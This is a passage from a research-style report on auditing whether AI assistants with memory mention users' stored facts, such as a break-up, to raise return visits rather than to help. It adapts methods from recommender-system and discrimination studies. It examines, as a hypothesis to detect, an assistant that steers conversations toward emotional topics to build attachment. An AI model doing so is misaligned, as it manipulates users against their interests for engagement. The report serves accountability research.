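Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, directly tested whether what users engage with differs from what they want. Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would reply or stay on a tweet for two minutes. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each person, and hid them during the collection. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

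Participants then took a survey that showed them both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also said how it made them feel about each political side.

Comparing against the chronological feed accounts for people's choice of whom to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will find angry tweets in both feeds, so the difference between the feeds is the evidence about the algorithm. The chronological feed was also a realistic alternative because, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in an earlier version of the paper, Twitter users could switch to it. The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

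| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement-based feed also contained more partisan tweets and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 standard deviations each), and its tweets made readers feel worse about that side.

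Twitter's own randomized experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. Users also rated its tweets slightly higher on average. Their dislike of its political tweets appeared only when those tweets were analyzed separately. An audit of an assistant should likewise report emotional facts separately, because users may be glad overall that it remembers things but still not want it to mention a break-up.

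In an exploratory analysis, the researchers built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than the engagement-based feed. But the improvement came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. An assistant that follows users' stated wishes can also cause problems. For example, a lonely user might ask it to talk about their loneliness in every chat, and could become more dependent on it as a result.

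The study covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Participants also rated tweets one by one, which differs from scrolling past them. Even the chronological feed partly reflects the algorithm, because over time the algorithm influences whom people follow and what they tweet.

Much of this design would work for an assistant. An auditor could collect replies, mark each stored fact they mention, and ask the user, "Do you want the assistant to bring up things like this when you ask for a packing list?" The answers would show what the user wants, which may differ from what was needed to answer the request. Building the third feed would be harder. Researchers can drop a tweet without changing the others, but a remark about the break-up may affect the tone of the whole reply, so the model would have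 to write a new one.

Privacy would also make the results of an AI assistant audit harder to check. Milli and colleagues collected only public tweets and released their data, which *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reused to study which political accounts gained visibility. Auditors of an assistant could rarely publish its replies, because they would be based on stored facts about real people.

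Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason why users' engagement differs from their wishes in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 US users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts users followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The values X's algorithm promoted tended to have a slight negative correlation with users' own (−0.15).

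Replies may be part of the cause. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies did not, and X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts that annoy them, the algorithm will learn to show them more of those posts. Michael Bernstein, the senior author, says in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that platforms misread angry reactions as a desire for more of the same. The researchers haven't tested this mechanism directly, and their data on individual reactions came from only 149 people.

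This problem could be worse for assistants, because users normally continue a chat by replying, even when they are complaining. One signal Meta used to select training examples for its AI characters was whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, and a user who quickly replies "please stop bringing that up" would count.

### Separating the user's taste from the recommender's push

Someone who watches far-right videos on YouTube may be following its recommendations or their own interests. To separate these two influences, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) gave several test accounts the same history and then made them behave differently (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*). The histories came from real people in a panel of US desktop users.

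For each of 125 people, four bots watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched. One bot then continued with the person's next 60 videos. The others ignored the person's choices and followed a rule, which was to watch the top recommendation beside the current video, a random one from the same list, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers then calculated

user's preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

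A positive result means that the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube's recommendations would have supplied. The result was positive for all three rules and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. These results apply to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, and the researchers scored whole channels, not individual videos.

Counting clicks on recommendations doesn't show how much activity the recommendations caused. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon customer who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. Counts of such clicks suggest that recommendations generate roughly 10–30% of a site's activity, but the customer might have searched for a hat anyway.

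An auditor who finds long conversations about a break-up has the same problem, because the user may be the one who keeps raising it. The auditor could start two accounts with the same history. In one, the auditor would send the messages that a real person sent next. In the other, a simulated user would ask only for practical things, answer any question the assistant asked, and never raise the break-up. If the break-up still kept coming up in the second account, the user's interest couldn't be the reason.

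A bot auditing YouTube can watch the next video, but a bot auditing an assistant has to write messages, so the auditor's rule for writing them will affect the results. Real chat histories are also much more sensitive than lists of videos, and replaying a donated history would give the company someone's private conversations a second time.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how quickly YouTube stopped recommending videos based on an old interest. Some bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to the history of someone who watched moderate content. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 more videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

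An equivalent test for an assistant would count how many chats it takes to stop bringing up the break-up after the user stops mentioning it. The YouTube bots squeezed months of viewing into two or three days, but auditors would have to run this test at a normal pace because an assistant may update its memory summary only once a day.

### Whether "Not interested" works

No published audit has tested ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again", but researchers have tested similar controls on YouTube and TikTok. For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) ran 140 test accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic, and most then used one method 40 times to try to remove the topic. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage, on average. Deleting videos from the watch history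 removed 77%, and "Don't recommend channel" removed 49%. In accounts that only refreshed the page, the topic's share rose by 32%. None of the methods had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a video.

Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* used 22,722 volunteers and reached a more negative conclusion. Mozilla gave them a "Stop Recommending" button and randomly assigned them to five groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a particular kind of feedback, such as "Dislike" or "Not interested". In the control group, as Mozilla explains, it sent nothing, which gave a baseline for how often bad recommendations appeared anyway. Fortune (2022) reports that Mozilla found YouTube's controls largely ineffective. YouTube objected that "Not interested" removes one video and isn't meant to block a topic, according to Lao Dong's *Does YouTube really respect user opinions?*

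The two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues' accounts used a control 40 times and did little else, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button when they chose and may have kept watching similar videos. A control can work well when someone uses it persistently and still disappoint most people. In Liu and colleagues' survey of US adults, 44% had not even heard of "Not interested".

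Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested whether the effect lasts on TikTok. They cloned accounts by recording the data that one account sent about its viewing, then sending the same data from new accounts. In an experiment with cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that marked them "Not interested", about the same as for accounts with no history.

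The researchers then had some accounts start watching the unwanted topic again. Among accounts that had only skipped the videos, the topic returned in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. It returned less often among accounts that had used "Not interested".

A test of the "Don't mention this again" control could combine these designs. The auditor would store the fact about the break-up in several accounts and count how often it appears in packing lists. They would then use the control in some accounts, delete the memory in others and leave the rest unchanged, since mentions may rise or fall anyway.

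On YouTube, "Don't recommend channel" nearly always removed the channel but left others on the same topic. Similarly, once an assistant has stopped bringing up a test user's break-up, the auditor should check whether it brings up related facts instead, such as the move out of the shared flat. The test should also cover voice chats and image requests, because a control may work in one part of a product but not in another. Finally, the test user could mention their ex in passing to see whether the assistant starts bringing up the break-up again.

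The auditor has to define success before the audit to avoid a dispute like the one between Mozilla and YouTube. OpenAI says only that the option reduces future references, so an occasional mention would fit that description, though many users would expect none.

Cloning would be less exact for an assistant. Each TikTok clone had the same viewing record, but a model may write different memories each time it reads the same messages. The auditor would have to check that the clones' stored memories match before starting the audit.

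### AI agents as test users

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, had GPT-4o operate 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on the day of the 2024 US presidential election. GPT-4o played 14 invented people, reading each post and choosing whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. This avoided the predictable behavior of scripted accounts and let the auditors vary a user's age, which they can't do with real people.

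Each invented person had 80 accounts. Twenty gave X that person's own age, gender and location. The other 60 formed three groups, each with one of these details changed. The model's instructions stayed the same, so differences between the groups should reflect how X responded to the details.

X's algorithmic feed contained 39% more toxic posts than the chronological feed. The increase was 80% for left-leaning agents and not significant for right-leaning agents. Changing an agent's age, gender or location had little consistent effect on average, but the effects varied more between the invented people than chance would explain. Of 252 separate comparisons, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as expected by chance. As in the trials of chatbot memory, particular users can be affected even when the average effect is near zero.

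To audit an assistant, an AI agent could ask for a packing list in its own words, answer follow-up questions and return the next day. The auditor would keep the agent's instructions the same and change one stored fact between two accounts. The agents on X wrote no posts, but an agent's answers to an assistant could become new memories, so after a few days the two accounts would differ in much more than the original fact. Like any test account, an agent also couldn't show whether mentioning a stored fact brings real people back to the assistant.

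### Audits with the company's help

Companies can see which posts or facts their systems considered and rejected, which outsiders usually can't, and they can run experiments on real users. Milli and colleagues describe an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other political side over periods of up to three months. Morosini and colleagues consider such experiments the strongest evidence about cause and effect, but the experiments are rare and need the platform's consent.

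In 2023 Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann proposed a more limited kind of cooperation that wouldn't require the auditor to see the platform's code. The auditor would submit content and a list of users, and the platform would return the scores its ranking algorithm gave that content for those users, with random noise added to protect their privacy.

A company could offer something similar for an assistant's retrieval. Auditors would submit a test request, such as one for a packing list, and learn how often the system retrieved emotional and practical facts across thousands of stores of facts. Since every store is different, the company would first have to label the facts by type. It would also have to count how often the replies mentioned them.

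In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to some internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. Detailed rules took effect in October 2025, and researchers apply through national regulators. The research must concern "systemic risks", which include serious harm to mental well-being, so a study of attachment could qualify. A company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

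Article 40 covers an assistant only if the Commission has designated it. If the designation applied only to the assistant's search function, the company could argue that it doesn't cover memories used to write a packing list. A separate right to publicly accessible data wouldn't help much, because memories are private. Researchers also can't request records that the company never made, such as a list of the facts the assistant retrieved for each reply.

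### A retention objective written as a formula

Auditors with internal access also need to recognize a retention objective. Pinterest's *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* gives one explicitly. In simplified form, the system should maximize the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ...

Each R corresponds to one recommendation. It is 1 if the user returns or stays active within a set period after the recommendation, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a lower value makes later returns count for less.

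Pinterest's team looked for behaviour that predicts return visits instead of training on this formula directly. They studied people who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks, and checked what predicted at least three active days in each of the next two. Saving images and exploring related ones were good signs. Glancing at many topics was a bad sign once the team allowed for how much each person had seen.

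The system then ranks images by a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + ...

Each p is the predicted probability of an action, such as saving an image, and each w is that action's weight. The team chooses weights that improve retention measures while keeping immediate engagement steady. In one test, rewarding deeper sessions raised the number of weekly active users by about 0.1%.

Someone who searched the ranking code for "retention" might therefore find only a weight for saves, and would need the team's analysis and test records to learn why it was there. A retention objective can also discourage annoying recommendations. Pinterest penalizes images that people open and close almost at once, and in a month-long test this penalty increased successful sessions and reduced how often people hid or reported images.

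An assistant could rank stored facts with the same kind of score, weighting predictions of whether a fact will help and whether the user will respond warmly. An auditor could read those weights, but they wouldn't include any preference the model had learned in training for mentioning emotional facts.

### What to compare an assistant with

Milli et al. and Morosini et al. could compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, but assistants have no equivalent of the chronological feed. Neutrality is hard to achieve even on social media. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* found that the first accounts its bots followed strongly affected the politics of what they saw later. An assistant's replies may similarly depend on which facts an auditor plants first.

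The easiest comparison is with the same assistant with memory switched off, and an outsider can run it. But that version can't bring up any stored facts, such as a break-up, so the comparison can't show whether the assistant with memory on brings up emotional facts more readily than others.

The closest equivalent of a chronological feed would be a system that always supplies the newest facts. The table shows which two facts each rule would supply for the packing list, based on the invented dates and similarities from the earlier retrieval example.

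| Rule | Facts supplied | Lists for which the break-up is supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | None | 0% |
| Newest facts | Break-up, knee injury | 100% |
| Closest match to the request | Hand luggage, knee injury | 0% |
| Random choice | Any two of the four | 50% |
| User's own choice (invented) | Hand luggage, Milo | 0% |

Suppose the real assistant supplies the break-up for 60% of lists. Morosini and colleagues measure amplification as

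(rate in the tested system ÷ rate in the comparison − 1) × 100%

The formula gives +20% compared with random choice and −40% compared with the newest facts, so the assistant seems to promote the break-up or hold it back, depending on the comparison. The formula doesn't work when the comparison rate is zero, so Morosini and colleagues also use simple differences, which here are +10 points for random choice, −40 for the newest facts and +60 for the other three rules.

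Random choice seems the best baseline for testing whether an assistant favours emotional facts, because it gives every stored fact the same chance of being mentioned. But it is a poor model of a useful assistant, since it would leave out the hand luggage half the time. It also can't reveal bias in what the assistant saved. Auditors still need a relevance baseline to judge whether a mention was necessary. Outsiders could test these selection rules only on a copy of the assistant built through the API, which may behave differently from the product.

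A company could also compare two working designs without calling either neutral. Northwestern (2026) describes an experiment comparing an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. The researchers found that diversifying feeds this way cut exposure to toxic content while people enjoyed the platform just as much. An assistant company could test its current retrieval against a version that supplies only the facts included in a relevance baseline. If people found the packing lists equally useful with far fewer mentions of the break-up, the company could no longer justify the extra mentions as help with packing.

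## Testing whether selection follows usefulness or retention

An assistant that mostly mentions facts that make users return may just be choosing useful ones, because useful facts also bring users back. The test therefore has to check whether, among equally useful facts, the assistant more often mentions those that bring users back. Nobody has published such a test on a deployed assistant, but economists have built close equivalents for welfare programmes and police searches.

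### The selection regression

The auditor takes many types of fact and fits this equation:

mention rate = a + b × help + c × return + error

- Mention rate is the percentage of ordinary replies to a given kind of request that mention the fact.
- Help is the effect of a mention on task success, in percentage points.
- Return is the effect of a mention on the share of users who come back within a week, also in percentage points.
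- a is the mention rate of a fact that has neither effect.
- b is how much the mention rate rises for each extra point of help, among facts with the same return effect.
- c is how much it rises for each extra point of return, among facts that help equally.
- Error is everything else, including chance.

If the assistant selects only for usefulness, c should be zero.

The two effects come from randomized experiments, but randomizing which facts the model reads isn't quite enough. If the model rarely mentions a fact it has read, reading that fact will have little effect on return visits. Frequently mentioned facts would then show larger effects on return visits because the assistant mentions them, while the auditor wants to know whether the assistant mentions them because they increase return visits. To avoid this, the system can write one reply that mentions the fact and one without the fact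 in its context, then send one of the two at random.

Here is an invented example with four types of fact and two assistants. The effects are in percentage points.

| Type of fact | Help | Return | Mention rate, assistant A | Mention rate, assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical limits (hand luggage) | 10 | 2 | 68% | 65% |
| Health (knee injury) | 6 | 1 | 41% | 41% |
| Relationships (break-up) | 0 | 3 | 11% | 5% |
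| Pets (Milo) | 0 | 1 | 5% | 5% |

The break-up and the dog are equally useless for packing, but assistant A mentions the break-up 6 points more often. The break-up's return effect is 2 points larger, so c is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. Assistant A also mentions practical limits 27 points more often than health. Their return effect is 1 point larger, which accounts for 3 of those points. The other 24 correspond to 4 extra points of help, so b is 24 ÷ 4 = 6. For assistant B, b is also 6, but c is zero. Both assistants mostly mention useful facts, and someone who looked only at the first two rows would hardly notice a difference between them.

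These numbers fit the equation exactly, which real ones wouldn't. Four rows are also far too few to estimate three coefficients. A real audit would need dozens of combinations of fact and request, such as the break-up paired with a request for a packing list, or with a request for a soup recipe.

The closest precedent is *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022), which presents a method for telling whether a policy favours some people because they benefit more or because it gives them more weight. The paper applies this method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid cash to poor households. The programme's scoring ranked indigenous households 47% higher than others, but a randomized rollout had shown that these households benefited much more. Adjusted for this difference, the ranking implied that a given benefit counted for 11.7% less if it went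 to an indigenous household.

They also estimated the weight the ranking gave to different outcomes; b and c are the corresponding weights for an assistant. For assistant A, c ÷ b is 0.5, so it selects facts as if one point of return were worth half a point of task success. In the Mexican data these weights were very imprecise, even with 6,642 households. The ranking was consistent with a day of school being worth anything from nothing to 36% of a day's consumption. An audit with a few dozen types of fact could easily produce an equally imprecise estimate of c.

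### How an innocent assistant can look guilty

The main risk is error in measuring how much each fact helps. Suppose the experiment underestimates how useful a stored fact about hand luggage is. The assistant still mentions the fact more often than its measured usefulness predicts. Mentioning it also makes people more likely to return, partly because it is useful, so in the regression the extra mentions will wrongly appear to be driven by retention.

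The size of this mistake depends on the measure's reliability, which is the share of the variation in measured help that reflects real differences between facts. It also depends on r, the correlation between help and return across facts. If return has no influence on selection, and the auditor has measured it perfectly, the regression will still give it a weight of

b × r × (1 − reliability) ÷ (1 − reliability × r²)

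In the next table, r is 0.5, and an innocent assistant mentions a fact 12 percentage points more often for each standard deviation of real help. The weights are in percentage points per standard deviation of real help or return.

| Measure of help | Estimated weight on help | Estimated weight on return |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Reliability 0.8 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Reliability 0.5 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
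| Left out altogether | None | 6.0 |

At a reliability of 0.5, return appears to matter about two-thirds as much as usefulness, when it doesn't matter at all.

A larger sample makes the false finding more convincing. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) uses the example of ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated 120 days of data and controlled for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4, instead of the recorded temperature. Ice cream sales still seemed to predict deaths in 92% of simulations. In another calculation with the same reliability, the rate of false findings was 19% with 300 observations and 76% with 30,000, even though the correlations in the larger sample were half as strong.

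Auditors still have reason to adjust for help. Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, show that adjusting for a badly measured factor brings the estimate closer to the truth in many realistic cases, as it does in the table. But the remaining bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows, as *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates in simulations. An auditor should therefore check whether c is larger than measurement error could produce, which a p-value for the hypothesis that c is zero doesn't show.

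The noise in measures of a memory's usefulness is large enough to matter. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether reminding a small coding agent of its last finding helped it solve problems. With the reminder, the agent solved 4 more of the first 48 tasks but 5 fewer of 50 new ones. Simply rerunning the agent without reminders changed its score by 6.3 percentage points.

Estimates of a fact's effect are even less reliable when the fact has few mentions. In the earlier example of a fact that was in the context for 6 of 90 conversations, the standard error was about 21 points. If the real effects of different facts have a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 10² ÷ (10² + 21²), or about 0.18. Raising it to 0.8 takes at least 100 mentions of each fact, and many more conversations without that fact.

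### Repeated measurements and useless facts

One remedy is to measure help twice, on separate halves of the users. The noise in the two halves is independent, so whatever the two sets of estimates share reflects real usefulness. The correlation between the sets gives the reliability of each. The auditor can then predict the second set from the first set and the return effects, and use these predictions in the regression instead of the raw estimates. With enough facts, this removes the false weight on return. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which build the reliability of each measure into the analysis.

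The two measurements must not make the same mistakes. Two AI judges that both give higher scores to replies with personal details would agree closely and both be wrong. *Regression with Many Generated Controls* (2026) treats each AI-generated measure as a noisy version of an underlying quantity, with errors that depend on the model, the prompt and the persona used. Varying all three helps only if the judges together capture what made the fact useful. Measures can also disagree because they capture different things. In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), the system Acontext retrieved slightly more records per run than another system, Hindsight, but the retrieved content overlapped much less with the answers.

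Another error arises when the same conversations supply both effects. A user who happens to get a good reply may also happen to return, so chance pushes both estimates in the same direction. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, faced this problem at Netflix, where they compared effects on short-term measures with effects on long-term ones across many experiments. In their analysis,

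observed covariance of effects = real covariance + covariance of the noise

Adding more experiments of the same size doesn't remove the last term. A jackknife corrects for it by pairing each user's result only with the average of other users' results, so no one's luck counts on both sides. In the selection regression, shared luck tends to push c down and could hide a real preference for facts that bring people back. Measuring help in one half of the users and return in the other also solves this.

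A simpler check uses facts known to be useless. For example, a dog's name or a favorite chess opening doesn't affect what someone should pack for a trip. If an assistant still mentions such facts more often when their return effects are larger, badly measured usefulness can't explain the pattern. The auditor has to choose these facts from the relevance baseline before measuring anything, because a fact that scored zero in a noisy experiment may still be useful.

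Useless facts also make a good comparison when measuring the effects of mentioning a fact. *Finding Is Not Returning, Returning Is Not Reconstructing* (2026) gave AI agents on a social platform either the history of a conversation or an unrelated history. In all six setups, the unrelated history raised the agents' reply rate in that conversation above the baseline, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of the conversation's own history. The histories differed in length and structure, so the cause is unclear. Still, an auditor who compares a mention of the break-up with no personal remark may be measuring the effect of any personal remark, not of mentioning the break-up in particular.

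Other features of a fact can also bias the regression. The user may have talked about the break-up last week and the chess opening a year ago, so the auditor should control for how recent each fact is and how often it has come up. But the auditor shouldn't control for everything. If a company had given emotional facts a higher retrieval score because they bring people back, controlling for emotional intensity would remove the effect the audit is looking for. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) calls this included-variable bias. The auditor can address it by publishing c with and without emotional intensity in the equation. If c falls to about zero when intensity is included, the auditor should then investigate why the system favours emotional facts.

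### Borderline facts

Economists have a test for discrimination that doesn't require data on everything the decision-maker knew. Gary Becker proposed it for bank loans. If a bank holds minority applicants to a higher standard, the ones it accepts should repay more often than other borrowers.

*Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 1999) applies the idea to police searches on a Maryland motorway. About 63% of the drivers police searched were black, compared with 18% of drivers on the road. But police found drugs on 34% of the black drivers they searched and 32% of the white ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the black-white disparity was consistent with police trying to find as many drugs as possible. The rate for Hispanic drivers was only 11%, which suggests that police searched them on weaker grounds. The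 conclusion also depends on what counts as a successful search, and the published version considers police who value only certain finds.

For an assistant, mentioning a fact corresponds to making a search, and improving the reply corresponds to finding drugs. If mentioning emotional facts improves packing lists less often than mentioning practical ones, the assistant may be applying a lower standard of usefulness to emotional facts.

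Comparing success rates has a known flaw, because the bar applies to borderline cases while the success rate averages over all mentions. Suppose an assistant mentions any fact with at least a 20% chance of improving the list. Practical facts have either a 1% or a 90% chance, and emotional facts either a 1% or a 40% chance. Mentions of practical facts will help 90% of the time and those of emotional facts only 40%, although the bar is the same. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a similar example with drivers and shows, using 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, that the flaw can produce misleading results in practice. The paper's alternative test estimates each group's bar and spread of probabilities together, which requires assumptions about the shape of that spread.

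Knowles and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that drivers respond to the police. If police search one group more, fewer people in that group carry drugs. This continues until searching anyone is equally worthwhile, so the average search is worth as much as a borderline one. The argument doesn't work for an assistant, because a break-up doesn't become less relevant to packing when the assistant mentions it more.

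With access to the retrieval scores, however, an auditor can look at borderline cases directly. Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues (2023), in *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness*, a study from Meta, compare items from different groups that received nearly the same score for the same request. Applied to stored facts, the measure would be

average of (help from the practical fact − help from the emotional fact)

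over all pairs in which the practical fact scored slightly lower. In the earlier invented retrieval formula, the hand luggage scored 27.2 and the break-up 29.2, so they would form such a pair if the auditor allowed a gap of up to 3 points. An average clearly above zero would mean that the score undervalues practical facts, at least as far as usefulness goes.

If the company reveals only the order of the facts, the auditor can compare neighbours in the ranking. Swapping two neighbours shouldn't systematically improve the result. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) applies this test to data from a LinkedIn job-notification system. Men ranked just below women tended to have better outcomes than those women, and a check against the underlying scores confirmed this. Neighbours can still differ a lot in quality, so this version may miss a small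 bias.

An assistant may have a low bar for emotional facts for reasons other than retention, so the auditor should repeat the comparison with return visits as the outcome. If borderline emotional facts help 2 points less than borderline practical ones but raise the return rate by 4 points more, the score trades help for return visits at the same rate as in assistant A. If they neither help more nor bring more people back, retention is a poor explanation for the lower bar.

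### What a positive result says about intent

If c is still clearly above zero after these checks, that would show that the assistant favours facts that bring people back, and does so more than the facts' usefulness explains. It wouldn't show that anyone wanted this. As Björkegren and colleagues note, their method recovers preferences consistent with a ranking, and the people behind the ranking may have had different preferences. They may have misjudged its effects or valued an outcome that the analyst left out.

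An auditor could easily leave comfort out of the regression. If a kind word about the break-up comforts people, and comforted people return, a regression without comfort will attribute the kindness to its effect on retention. The auditor can add a measure of comfort, for instance by asking users weeks later whether they were glad the assistant had raised the subject. But if comfort and return go together for nearly every fact, no regression can separate their effects.

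Even a company that wants only to benefit its users could produce a positive c. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that tries to maximize users' welfare but observes only their behaviour. Each user has an impulsive side, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective side, which decides only when the impulse is absent. Sessions can get longer because the reflective side is getting more value or because the impulsive side is in control more often, and the platform can't tell which from the length alone. They compare the platform to a host who refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

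In their model, a user's reflective side decides whether to visit, which would make return visits a better sign of welfare than long sessions. This partly supports OpenAI's argument that people return because ChatGPT is useful. But a lonely person may also open a chat on impulse. If a company counted such visits as proof of benefit, it would select for attachment while believing it was selecting for usefulness.

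### Versions that differ in one goal

Comparing two versions of the system comes closest to showing why it brings up a fact. The company trains both from the same starting model, with the same data, retrieval software and instructions. It rewards one for task success and gives the other the same reward plus one for predicted return visits. The auditor then gives both versions the same stored facts and requests. If the first mentions the break-up in 5% of packing lists and the second in 11%, while both mention the hand luggage equally often, the added reward probably caused the difference.

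The comparison also reduces the measurement problem. If both versions respond to usefulness equally strongly, error in the measure of help inflates c by the same amount in each, so it cancels when one value of c is subtracted from the other. Anwar and Fang (2005), in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches*, similarly compare police officers of different races with one another. Comparing versions can't detect a bias that both inherited from the starting model, just as their test can't detect a prejudice that all the officers share.

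Two training runs with the same reward can also turn out differently by chance, so the company should train several versions with each reward and treat each run, rather than each reply, as one observation. That is expensive for a large model, but it could start with small ones.

A launch criterion is harder to vary because it acts by choosing among finished versions, but an auditor can test different criteria on the company's archive of past A/B tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) takes a rule such as "launch if this metric goes up", applies it to past experiments, and adds up the effect the launches would have had on the outcome the company ultimately cares about. An auditor could instead add up the change in unneeded mentions. Suppose candidates that raised the return rate also raised mentions of the break-up by 1.5 points on average, while candidates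 that raised task success raised them by 0.2 points. Launching by return rate would then favour versions that bring up the break-up more often.

The auditor has to test the criterion the company actually used. Bibaut and colleagues explain that retention responds too weakly and too slowly for most experiments, so technology companies often rely on short-term measures that correlate with it. A rule based on hearts or messages per day could have the same effect as one based on return visits.

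### How many observations it takes

To compare two return rates, p₁ and p₂, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

For a change from 50% to 52%, this is 7.84 × 0.4996 ÷ 0.0004, which gives the earlier figure of about 9,800 observations in each group. Detecting a 1-point change needs about 39,200 per group, and a 4-point change needs about 2,400.

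Comparing two effects takes more observations than measuring one. If emotional and practical facts each have their own comparison group, the auditor needs about 19,600 observations in each of the four groups to detect that mentioning emotional facts raises the return rate by 2 percentage points more than mentioning practical facts does.

The regression needs even more observations because it uses the return effect of every type of fact. Noise in the estimates of those effects shrinks c and can hide a retention preference. If the real effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, a reliability of 0.8 requires a standard error of 1 point. That takes about 5,000 observations with a mention and 5,000 without for each type, or about 400,000 for 40 types. A large company could collect that many, but an outside auditor would have to rely on the company's data or settle for the borderline test.

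### The nearest existing data

Research on chatbot memory has so far covered parts of this test. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2026) wrote in April that a few recent papers offered the first systematic glimpse of how features such as memory work. Akbulut and colleagues randomized memory as a whole, not by type of fact. *MemUse* (2026) found that users tended to be more satisfied with sessions in which the assistant worked a memory naturally into its reply, but the link wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). The comparison covered 48 sessions, only 11 of which had such a reply, and did not randomize the memories.

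*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) comes closer, because it reports both what an AI companion could have said and what it did say. The companion generated thoughts in the background and then decided whether to voice them. It voiced 123 of 19,734 thoughts triggered by a memory (0.62%), compared with 0.76% of those triggered by the conversation and 1.05% of spontaneous ones. Users replied within an hour to 18% of the voiced thoughts triggered by a memory, 23% of those triggered by the conversation and 21% of the spontaneous ones. These figures can't show what the companion selected for, since there are only three categories and no measure of usefulness. But the log does show that in 62.6% of evaluations, a rule had blocked the thought for repeating the theme of the companion's last five turns. An auditor who left repetition out of the regression would miss the main factor in which memories this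 companion mentioned.

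## What to log so that the choice can be checked later

The log in *Where the Evidence Lives* was informative because it recorded the thoughts the companion never voiced and the rule that blocked them. By the time an auditor asks why an assistant mentioned a break-up in a packing list, the stored facts will have changed and the company may have replaced the model. The system therefore has to record, when it writes the reply, how it selected the facts.

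Ordinary logs hold only part of this record. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, they typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. An auditor could learn from them that the assistant mentioned the break-up, but not which stored facts it left out. The fuller record described here is a proposal.

### The fields

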